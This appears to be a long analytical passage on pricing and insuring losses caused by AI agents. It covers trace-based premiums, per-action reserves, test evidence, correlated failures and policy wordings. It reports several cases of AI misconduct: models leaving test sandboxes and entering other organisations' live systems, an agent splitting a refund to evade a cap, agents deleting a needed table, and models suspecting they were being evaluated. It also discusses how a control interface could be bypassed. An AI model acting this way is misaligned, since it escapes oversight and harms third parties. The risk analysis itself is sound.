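0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

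The average over the ten actions is 0.070. Xu and colleagues take 0.621 as the tail, so *R* is 0.290 and the chance of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake and no deductible, the expected loss is $6,453. They put CVaR95 at about $18,327, use a tail loading of 0.3 and add $50 for administration:

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

Two of these inputs don't fit the definitions. The worst 20% of ten actions is two actions, and the average of 0.621 and 0.081 is 0.351. Using this average lowers the chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The second input, CVaR95, is too low. If failures happen in more than 5% of cases and cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases must cost at least that much on average. The two corrections happen to nearly cancel out, and the premium becomes about $12,800.

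The corrections matter more for the decision to intervene. In the example, an alarm goes off when the chance of failure exceeds 15% and the current action is hard to reverse. The alarm goes off at the migration with the published figures but not with the corrected ones.

Each premium covers only one job and is over 40% of the amount at stake. Xu and colleagues assume an engineer's review costs $80. On their figures, the review pays for itself if it prevents at least 1.3% of the expected loss, so the sensible response to this quote is to have an engineer check the migration before it runs.

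An insurer would also have trouble quoting $12,324 in advance, because the figure depends on what the agent does later. The paper suggests a running price index that rises and falls with the estimated chance of failure. In the example, the index would rise almost fourfold at the migration. A customer could avoid the increase by stopping the session just before a risky step and starting a new one, so the contract would need to bill at the index recorded when the alarm went off.

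### Results on synthetic and real traces

The main pricing test used 25,000 synthetic episodes, covering four types of customer and four types of task. With one flat price, the average gap between the price and the labelled loss was $17,700. Pricing by trace reduced the gap to $569. Under the flat price, customers with low-risk tasks overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. A further simulation showed adverse selection, with low-risk customers leaving and the flat price rising towards the cost of the financial customers.

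Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. The agents' actions are real, but the customers, assets and losses come from the researchers' rules. To test whether the method worked for unfamiliar types of customer, they set prices using three customer types and tested them on the fourth. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for software companies. It fell by a smaller proportion for financial customers, from $6,080 to $1,890, though only 41 episodes involved them.

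The real traces also served to compare ways of preventing losses.

| Policy | Episodes reviewed | CVaR95 after review |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a premium only | None | About $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

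The trace-based rule cut tail loss by 72%, with fewer episodes reviewed than under the other two rules. Premiums alone left tail loss unchanged, however accurate they were. The simulation guaranteed this result because premiums could not affect what the agents or their owners did. A real company might respond to a high premium by narrowing its agent's permissions.

The 72% is also less impressive than it looks. Nobody reviewed these episodes to find mistakes; the calculation assumes that a review removes a set share of the expected loss. The trace-based rule also uses that same expected loss to select episodes for review, so it can target the largest labelled losses, which gives it an advantage over the rule based on dangerous tools.

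### How much of the accuracy is built in

Most of the $569 figure probably results from how the simulation generates its data. The simulation first draws a hidden chance of failure for each episode. It then generates the agent's action scores from that number, with a little random noise, and sets the labelled loss to the same number multiplied by an average severity for the task. Because the trace and the loss share a source, the estimated chance of failure ranks episodes almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.948. Xu and colleagues describe the risk scores in a related portfolio simulation as "correlated with ground truth by construction".

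The pricing rule may have had an even more direct advantage. According to one passage in the appendix, it uses only features of the trace and the task category, but another passage lists expected loss among its inputs. If the second passage is correct, the rule is given a figure very close to the price it is supposed to calculate.

Much of the mispricing under the flat price comes from differences between types of task. In the paper's scenario table, the average expected claim is $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. A flat price equal to the average of these four figures, $19,900, would overcharge the three cheaper categories by $17,000 to $19,600 and undercharge the financial one by $55,300, which closely matches the reported cross-subsidy. An insurer could remove these average gaps by asking what kind of task the agent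 does, without reading any logs.

Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test against real outcomes, checking whether their risk signal could predict which tasks the agent would fail in 5,000 SWE-smith traces. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their model reached 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls. They prefer their model because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it gave a trace a high score.

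The trace score *R*, which is used to calculate the expected claim, reached only 0.548 on its own, barely better than guessing. The paper describes the 0.637 model as the same score with two calibrated numbers, but rescaling a score in this way can't improve its ranking unless it reverses the order. The better model must have used other information from the trace. By the paper's own measure, it achieved 78% of the neural network's improvement over guessing, while *R* achieved 27%.

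Failing a task is also different from causing a loss. An agent can give up on a bug without damaging anything, or fix the bug but delete a customer's data in the process. In a small test on customer-service tasks, failed tasks could even be less likely to cause a loss than completed ones, because some agents failed when company policy stopped them from acting at all.

The human audit does little to settle whether the loss figures are accurate. An expert reviewed 300 of the real traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. On the audit sheet, the reasoning behind the loss figure received a full "yes" for only 53.7% of traces and a "partial" for the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses, which they based on public incidents rather than insurers' settled claims.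 They present the results as evidence about which policies do better than others, "not final actuarial rates".

### Solvent insurers and missing buyers

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Xu and colleagues counted it as solvent if a period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs, without other capital or reinsurance. Their baseline premium was modelled on the Agentic Risk Standard, which gives a discount for collateral.

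| Tail loading λ | Solvent with the baseline premium | Solvent with the tail charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |

A baseline solvency of 1.7% is suspiciously low. If premiums matched the expected claims of the people who bought cover, they should cover the claims in roughly half of the simulated portfolios. The baseline premiums must therefore have been too low, perhaps because the pricing deducted collateral, or because buyers chose the most underpriced cover. An insurer that holds the collateral would be safer than this comparison suggests.

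The tail charge also deterred buyers. With λ at 0.3, 14.8% of them took cover, compared with 31.1% under the baseline. Giving the baseline better risk estimates raised participation to 57.4%, but its premiums were still too low. No setting Xu and colleagues tried at this tail loading kept the insurer solvent 95% of the time, and the best reached about 43%. They conclude that such an insurer would need policy limits, reinsurance or a public backstop.

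The participation rate in a simulation depends heavily on how it models buyers. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* also prices cover from agent runs, using 68,058 tasks that agents carried out in sandboxes. Fixed rules turned the results into losses for 300 simulated firms, and a language model made the firms' decisions. By the end, 97% of the firms using AI had insurance. They had paid $7.80 million in premiums and received $4.70 million in claims, so the insurers stayed comfortably solvent. With insurance, AI adoption reached 84.4%, compared with 75.0% without it, and bankruptcies averaged 1.33 instead of 4.33.

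These averages come from only three pairs of simulations. The model also holds moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it may overstate the benefits of insurance. Neither simulation reliably forecasts demand, because participation was 14.8% in one and 97% in the other, and no real company chose to buy anything in either.

### Why prices need a bounded role

Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns how much data an insurer needs before trace-based prices are more accurate than a flat price. Suppose that half of an agent's traces have an expected claim of $1,000 and half have one of $9,000. A flat price of $5,000 is off by $4,000 for every trace, so knowing the type of trace reduces the average squared error by $4,000², or 16 million. Xu and colleagues call this gain Δ. If all traces have the same expected claim, Δ is zero and reading them doesn't improve the price.

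The insurer has to learn the prices from past episodes, and its estimates will contain errors. The theorem guarantees that trace-based pricing wins once the number of comparable episodes is large enough, where the number needed grows roughly in proportion to

*B*⁴ × *d* / Δ²

*B* is the largest possible claim and *d* is the number of features the insurer uses to describe a trace. A defined role limits *d* to the number of features per step multiplied by the maximum number of steps. With 10 features per step and at most 20 steps, *d* is at most 200. With 50 features per step and 400 steps, *d* could be 20,000, and the guarantee would need about 100 times as many episodes. A lower policy limit would also reduce the number of episodes needed, by a factor of 16 if it halved *B* and Δ stayed the same.

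A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tools, tasks or steps, so *d* has no limit and the theorem gives no guarantee. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer should cover an agent in a particular role rather than the agent itself. For example, a company might insure "migrations on these six tables, with these permissions" and buy separate cover for the same agent's work on refunds.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of episodes, but an insurer might manage with far fewer, so it doesn't prove that general-purpose agents are impossible to price. An insurer could also compress any trace into a few features, as Xu and colleagues do when they reduce a trace to a single number, *R*. They accept that prediction may be possible in principle, but argue that a claims adjuster couldn't defend a price based on an arbitrary compression.

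A stronger argument for bounded roles is that the theorem assumes every episode is an independent draw from the same distribution. A thousand successful bug fixes are weak evidence of how an agent will handle its first lease negotiation. Changing the model breaks the assumption even in a narrow role, since the old traces may no longer predict the agent's behaviour and one faulty update can affect every customer at once.

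PocketOS gave its agent a narrow task, but the agent's role was broad because it could reach an account-wide token. An insurer that priced the staging task from earlier staging traces would have had no data on what happened next.

### A reserve before each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, does the calculation before the agent acts. Chen's Actuarial Action Interface sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, the interface sets aside a reserve for the possible loss. If the remaining budget can't cover the reserve, the interface carries out a safer substitute, called the safe default.

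Every action falls into one of seven classes, and the contract fixes the safe default for each class in advance.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Count the rows in a table | Run it as proposed |
| Add data | Insert a row | Run it as proposed |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below the cap | Run it as proposed |
| Change data | Update a row | Record the change without making it |
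| Destroy data | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Refund more than the cap | Draft it for human approval |
| Outside commitment | Book a flight or email a customer | Pass it to a person |

The first three classes require no reserve, so reading costs nothing, as in Xu and colleagues' method. Chen still keeps a separate limit on reads for privacy reasons.

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) defines the charge for an action as the risk of taking it minus the risk of taking its safe default. One suitable risk measure is the entropic measure, (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss)), which gives extra weight to large losses. Suppose deleting a table has a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and the safe default, logging the proposal, has no chance of causing a loss. The expected loss from deleting the table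 is $1,000, but with γ at 0.0002, the charge is about $2,470.

The interface first quotes a reserve for an action. It then deducts the reserve from the budget and issues a permit for that action alone. Finally, it carries out the action if the database is still in the same state as when the reserve was quoted. The agent never holds the database password, but this protection depends on the agent having no other way into the database. Chen excludes stolen or exposed credentials, and a token like the one at PocketOS would let an agent bypass the interface.

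Chen proves that, if each reserve is a valid upper estimate, the risk charges for the actions that go ahead will, with high probability, not exceed the starting budget. If the contract allows a 5% chance of error over 100 actions, an equal split allows 0.05% for each action, so every reserve has to be set very cautiously. In the later paper on gaming, Chen reports an average reserve of about 7,131 in one set of runs, roughly five times the realised loss of 1,350 per destructive event. The interface does not return the difference to the budget.

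The choice of boundary also matters. In one stress test, an agent split a $500 refund into ten $50 coupons. Each coupon was under the cap, so the first version of the contract required no reserve and paid out the whole $500. The revised contract adds up the payments and charges 1.5 times the amount by which the total exceeds $50, which is $675 however the agent divides the refund. It also prices the whole bundle before releasing any coupon, because otherwise the agent could issue some of them before the budget ran out.

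### Capital needed in four settings

Chen measured the smallest budget at which the interface let through half of the agents' priced actions, weighted by importance in some settings. The final column shows this budget divided by the average reserve needed to let all of them through.

| Setting | Evidence | Budget for half | Share of full reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated cases | 289 | 0.56 |
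| Online retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 1.44 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 0.98 |
| Database changes | 360 replayed runs | 6,457 | 0.67 |

The largest budget is 22 times the smallest. The true gap may be wider, because Chen writes elsewhere in the paper that the database figure lies above 8,000, the highest budget tested. Chen attributes the order to irreversibility, since a deleted table is harder to recover than a refund. That is plausible, but the reserves also reflect the loss amounts Chen chose for each setting. In the final column, the largest figure is less than three times the smallest, so most of the 22-fold difference comes from the assumed losses.

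The refund simulation is the best evidence that a budget can do more than block everything. With no controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action released about 75% of the agent's authority and reduced the loss only to $287. The interface with a budget of 700 released 77% and cut the loss to $147, because it let the cheaper actions through and held back the riskiest. The simulation also counted the cost of refusing a legitimate refund, so the interface couldn't do well just by refusing every refund. But the simulation covered only five cases, and Chen wrote the loss rules.

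### Refusal and price in the live database test

In the live test, three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, proposed changes to a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. Chen assigned a loss of $1,350 to a mistake in the first task and $700 to a mistake in the second. He ran each combination of model, task and budget five times.

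With a budget of 500, the interface prevented the loss in all 30 runs, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359. After the interface first refused a proposal, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals that required a reserve, depending on the model and task.

When the interface had a budget of 6,500, that was enough to cover the deletion. Both GPT models destroyed the table in all five runs. DeepSeek destroyed it in two runs, for an average loss of $540, and never proposed the deletion in the other three.

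The refusal to execute, not the price, prevented the losses. At the lower budget, a simple rule against deleting tables would have protected this table just as well. At the higher budget, the interface charged the full reserve and the table was still lost. If the reserve had been real money, it could have paid for the damage more than four times over. In the foundations paper, Chen describes the budget result as an accounting guarantee and says that charges need not make outcomes safer. An agent might respond to a charge by choosing a different action that does more harm.

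DeepSeek's restraint suggests that an insurer should consider which model a company uses, although five runs are too few to rank the three models. A company would then have a reason to claim to run a safer model than it does. Chen shows that to deter this, the penalty must be at least the gain from lying divided by the chance of being caught. If a false declaration saves $1,000 and the insurer detects one in five, the penalty must be at least $5,000.

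A price could still prevent losses earlier, when a company decides how large a budget to buy. A company might prefer to pay an engineer to approve a table deletion than to pay for holding 6,500 in reserve so that an agent can delete the table unsupervised. The live test couldn't show whether companies would do this, because Chen set the budgets and nobody had to pay for them.

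## What tests and incidents say about frequency, severity and shared failures

The experiments on agent logs relied on losses that researchers had assumed. Underwriters also have little real loss data, because few companies have ever claimed for a loss caused by an AI agent. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives this shortage as one reason the risk is hard to price. Underwriters can still learn something from tests, usage records and the few public incidents.

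### Pricing without a claims history

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout and colleagues set out a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that tests can substitute for claims data. The case for tests is still reasonable, because they examine the system a company runs today rather than the systems behind last year's claims at other companies.

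Probability here means the chance of a loss per unit of use. The underwriter estimates it from performance evaluations, which measure how often the agent fails at realistic tasks. Severity is the cost of a failure. To estimate the worst case, the underwriter relies on red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent leak data or send money to the wrong place. Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of model calls in a year. Trout and colleagues would like model providers to supply this figure automatically, much as tracking devices in commercial vehicles send driving data to motor insurers.

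The system term adjusts the price for how the company has set up the agent, and the sector term adjusts it for the company's line of business. One guideline, the "rule of two", allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and contacting outsiders or making important changes. An underwriter might charge more for an agent that has all three.

Suppose that the company gives the agent 5,000 tasks a year, that one task in 10,000 ends in a harmful failure, and that such a failure costs $40,000 on average. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. Multiply this by three invented factors: 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for financial work and 1.3 for accumulation risk (the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once). If profit is 10% of the premium, the premium is about $34,700.

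The formula can count safeguards twice. If they were switched on during the tests, the failure rate already reflects them, and the factor of 0.8 gives the company a second discount. The accumulation loading is also doubtful, because it shrinks with the company's own expected loss. A careful company may be almost as exposed to a faulty update as a careless one using the same model, so a fixed charge would make more sense.

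Severity is harder to test than probability. Red teaming can prove that an outcome is possible but can't rule one out, so Trout and colleagues go too far when they write that it bounds the upper end of the losses. A list of everything the agent's credentials allow would give a safer bound. At PocketOS, the token could delete the live volume whether or not a tester had thought of trying it. An insurer can estimate typical costs from similar losses without AI, such as data breaches. Public incident databases are little help because they rarely give a cost in dollars.

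### Breach rates in tests

Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

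These figures are rates per scenario, not yearly claim rates. They come from an environment that Anthropic had weakened, and most ordinary tasks give an agent less opportunity to break out. A breach may also cause no loss. To turn the 3.1% into a claim rate, an insurer needs to know what share of tasks offer a similar opportunity and what share of breaches cause a loss. Suppose a company gives its agent 100,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity, and 2% of breaches cause a loss. The agent then commits about three breaches a year and causes a loss about once every 16 years. If one task in 100 offers the opportunity, it causes a loss about every 19 months. The test doesn't measure either share, and the premium depends on them just as much as on the 3.1%.

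The comparison between models is more useful. If nothing else changes, a company that switches from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 might expect about one-thirteenth as many breaches of this kind. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% shouldn't affect the premium, because it could easily be due to chance even with 1,000 scenarios for each model.

Measured rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its rates of attempted cheating in tests as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. It also describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

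### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose that an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a breach. If the true breach rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^3,000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives about the same limit.

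A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 breaches in a million comparable runs. If each breach costs $10,000, the expected loss on those runs could be anything from almost nothing to $10 million, so the perfect test result barely narrows the range of possible premiums. The tester would need about 3 million clean runs to rule out a rate above one breach per million.

Test runs may not be independent. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 10%. An underwriter therefore needs to know how many different situations the test covered as well as how many runs it had.

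Tests work much better for common errors than for rare ones. If an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, 3,000 runs will show about 60 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. Tests therefore allow the most accurate pricing for frequent, small losses, but under Clarke's theory index contracts are more useful for rare disasters.

### Agents that suspect a test

A premium based on tests assumes that the agent will behave the same way at work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% for an earlier model,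 Mythos Preview, across Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The tests differed, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

If the same 96% applied to the 3,000 clean runs, only 120 of them would be free of suspicion. Those 120 runs alone would put an upper bound of about 2.5% on the breach rate, which allows up to 25,000 breaches in a million runs instead of 1,000. The insurer need not charge 25 times as much, because suspicion may not change what the agent does. But 120 runs are too few to find out, so a cautious insurer would raise the premium somewhat or lower the coverage limit.

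Records of real work would be better evidence, since an agent handling real orders presumably has less reason to suspect a test. An insurer could offer a low limit at first and raise it as records accumulate. Trout and colleagues doubt that this traditional approach can work for AI agents, because the technology changes faster than records build up.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Agents have caused real intrusions during what their developers intended as tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* adds that the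 task was to test hacking ability, and that nobody had told the agent to go onto the open internet.

The incident was clearly a scope breach, but Claims Journal reports no damage from it. Hugging Face presumably had to investigate and secure its systems, and an indemnity policy might have paid for that work and little else. An option on "an AI agent enters another company's live systems without permission" would have paid in full. The incident gives an underwriter evidence of how often such breaches happen, but almost none of how much they cost.

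OpenAI's disclosure showed whose models were responsible, which is often the hardest fact to establish. The kind of failure is less clear. Browne Jacobson argues that the agent didn't malfunction, because breaking in was the most efficient way to do its assigned task. A contract that paid only for a malfunction might therefore not have paid.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered another organisation's systems without permission. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found the same four cases and no others as serious.

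Three cases in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The two rates describe nearly the same events, but the second is about 2,600 times lower because most of the extra transcripts came from other kinds of work. An insurer of cybersecurity testing would want a rate closer to the first, and an insurer of refund agents could not use either rate.

All four cases also came from one configuration error, which left tests built by the same evaluation partner connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An insurer that counted them as four independent events would overestimate how often ordinary failures happen and underestimate how many claims one mistake can produce. Responsibility is also divided, because the partner built the environment and Anthropic supplied the model without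 the safeguards it has when customers use it.

Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing the uncertainty created by the disclosures of these incidents.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues also try to measure whether AI is causing fewer incidents per unit of use. They build two indices, set both to 1 in 2023, and divide one by the other.

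| Index | What it averages | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits | 3.77 |
| Usage | Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, text processed by models, and business spending on models (counted twice) | 19.26 |

The ratio fell by about 80% in two years. When Trout and colleagues leave out any one series, the 2025 ratio is between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also falls in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two series. The exception measures incidents using only the companies' disclosures, which have very little data for 2023.

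The direction of the change is therefore fairly robust, but its size is uncertain. The AI Incident Database depends on press coverage, which may fall as failures become routine. Company disclosures include account bans and prevented harms, and their totals rise when a company searches harder. Text volumes rise when models reason at greater length, even if they do no more work. The only comparison within one company, between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, shows a fall of just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

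Other incident data are built similarly. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 entries from three public repositories and represents each entry with one media article. The PocketOS deletion is in two of those repositories, so an insurer that simply added up entries could count it twice.

A larger problem for agents is that the index mostly measures something else. It counts a banned chatbot account and a deleted database as one incident each and ignores cost. If the average incident became more than about five times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, losses per unit of use rose despite the 80% fall. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, whereas in 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in Google's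 AI search results that had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

The index supports charging by use. Usage grew 19-fold, so incidents nearly quadrupled even though the ratio of incidents to usage fell. An insurer that bases premiums on revenue or staff numbers would collect about the same from a customer whose agents now do 19 times as much work. However, the ratio would be a poor basis for an option on behaviour, because leaving out a single series could raise its 2025 value by more than half or cut it by about 40%.

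### How quickly old data lose their value

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold during a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues, writing in July, used a doubling time of roughly four months, which implies eightfold growth.

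A longer time horizon lets companies give agents larger jobs with fewer checks, but it doesn't necessarily mean more breaches. Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, although METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above even Fable 5.1, which came between them, on tasks with checkable answers. Old data can therefore make a premium too high as well as too low. An insurer still using Mythos 5's results in November to price sandbox breaches would have charged a Mythos 5.2 user about 13 times too much. The next model could reverse the improvement, and Anthropic warns in its risk report that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

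Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a company that always used the newest version would have run three models in the first five months of a yearly policy that began on 9 June. The intervals may shorten, since METR estimates that AI research inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would (cited in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

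An insurer could give older claims less weight. If it halved a claim's weight every 3.6 months, 1,000 claims spread evenly over three years would count as only about 144 new ones. That rate is a guess, because nobody knows whether claims go out of date as fast as models improve. Trout and colleagues prefer frequent retesting, for example every quarter. They point out that nuclear insurers priced accidents accurately in the 1970s with very little data, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. But an agent's model may change twice between inspections, while a reactor stays much the same.

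### Shared failures and the limits of pooling

Independent losses average out as an insurer sells more policies, but a failure shared by many policyholders does not.

Suppose that the mean claim per policy is $10,000 in an ordinary year, but each year has a 1% chance of a shared failure that raises it to $500,000. The overall mean is

0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $14,900

If *s* is the standard deviation of individual claims within a year, the variance of the average claim over *n* policies is

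*s*²/*n* + 0.01 × 0.99 × ($490,000)²

Selling more policies shrinks only the first term. The square root of the second term is about $49,000, more than three times the mean claim. The table uses an *s* of $100,000.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, no shared failure | Standard deviation per policy, 1% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $111,300 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $49,800 |
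| 10,000 | $1,000 | $48,800 |

With 10,000 policies at the fair price, the insurer collects $149 million a year. A shared failure costs it about $5 billion, or more than 33 years of premiums. Selling twice as many policies doubles both the annual premiums and the loss.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a more general result for agents that share a model. The average loss in the worst cases, measured by CVaR95, can't fall below a certain floor, however many agents there are. The paper concludes that monitoring can't lower this floor, and that only prevention or less dependence on one model can. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review can't catch an irreversible action in time. An interface like Chen's, which checks each action before it runs, would count as prevention if it worked. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't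 show how high the floor is in practice.

Spreading policies across model providers helps somewhat. If the policies are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation in the example falls to about $28,000. Getting much lower would be hard, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market that Trout and colleagues describe. Products with different names can also run on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an insurer with half its customers on each has not diversified. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead, according to Pogorelec, and the policy may not mention those models.

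Some causes of loss affect customers of every provider. Trout and colleagues list a court ruling that widens liability, a flaw in a protocol that most agents use, hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another, and an outage at one of the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud computing. They consider the risk low or manageable for now, partly because developers have patched the known flaws before any caused a major loss.

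Many developers also keep a second provider's model as a backup, which helps when the first stops responding. But an agent that is deleting the wrong records still appears to be working, so nothing would prompt a switch to the backup.

Index contracts and options have the same problem, because if the trigger is a fault in a named model, the seller owes every holder at once. The seller can cap its losses with a lower limit, and insurers already use low limits and exclusions to do this. If a limit kept the mean claim in a shared failure to $100,000, the overall mean in the example would be $10,900 and the standard deviation would fall to about $9,000. The average policyholder would then have to cover the other $400,000 itself, in a year when its customers and suppliers might also have losses from the same failure.

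A catastrophe bond could cover part of that gap, since investors can spread their money over many unrelated risks. But an AI failure large enough to trigger the bond might also reduce the value of the technology shares that many of those investors own.

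## What policies cover and how the law classifies these contracts

A policy's limit matters only if the policy covers what the agent did. Few public records show insurers paying or refusing claims over AI agents, so the best evidence comes from policy wordings and insurers' descriptions of their products.

### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources. The insurer had no visible position on 969 of them. The other 461 divide as follows.

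| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent, so the policy neither covers nor excludes the threat expressly | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% figure measures what insurers say they cover, not what they pay out. For example, if a product page named hallucination, the coders recorded it as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. They had no claims data because none had been published for any of the AI products.

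The percentages also depend on how the table counts. Two kinds of prompt injection appear as separate threats, although they almost always occur together. Two products, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the cyber insurer Coalition, supply 85 of the 243 claims of cover. The most widely available US exclusion counts against only three threats, because the coders read it narrowly. If it excluded all 55 threats, the share claiming cover would fall to about 47%.

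Wide cover does not mean that insurers cover the most common problems. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, the same research group found no cases of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven products claim to cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products claim to cover it.

### What event each product pays on

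Three of the 55 threats resemble scope breaches: misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and rogue agents.

| Product | Event that leads to payment | Tool misuse | Privilege abuse | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | No position | No position | No position |
| Armilla | Someone claims against the policyholder over a model error or agent failure | Claims cover | Claims cover | Claims cover |
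| AIUC | Someone claims against the policyholder over harm such as false output or leaked data | Claims cover | Claims cover | Claims cover |
| Testudo | Someone claims against the policyholder over its use of AI | Claims cover | No position | Claims cover |
| Standard cyber policy | A security event as the policy defines it | Claims cover | Claims cover | No position |

Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs performance guarantees, since 2018. If a software company guarantees that its agent will read 98% of invoices correctly and the agent reads only 95% correctly, the company owes its customers compensation, and Munich Re backs that promise. This resembles an index contract because a measurement triggers the claim. But a performance guarantee is a poor fit for rare breaches, because an agent that handles 99.9% of its tasks correctly could meet its guarantee for the year even if it deleted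 a database in one of the others.

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell liability cover. Based on their public material, this cover would have helped PocketOS if the car rental businesses had sued, but it would not have paid for PocketOS's own staff hours. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties the cover to an audit against its own standard. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, the same month Testudo began underwriting.

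Several products in the study are surplus-lines policies, which in the US are sold by insurers without an ordinary state licence. Their customers may have less protection if the insurer fails. A buyer should count this as part of the basis risk, as in Clarke's model.

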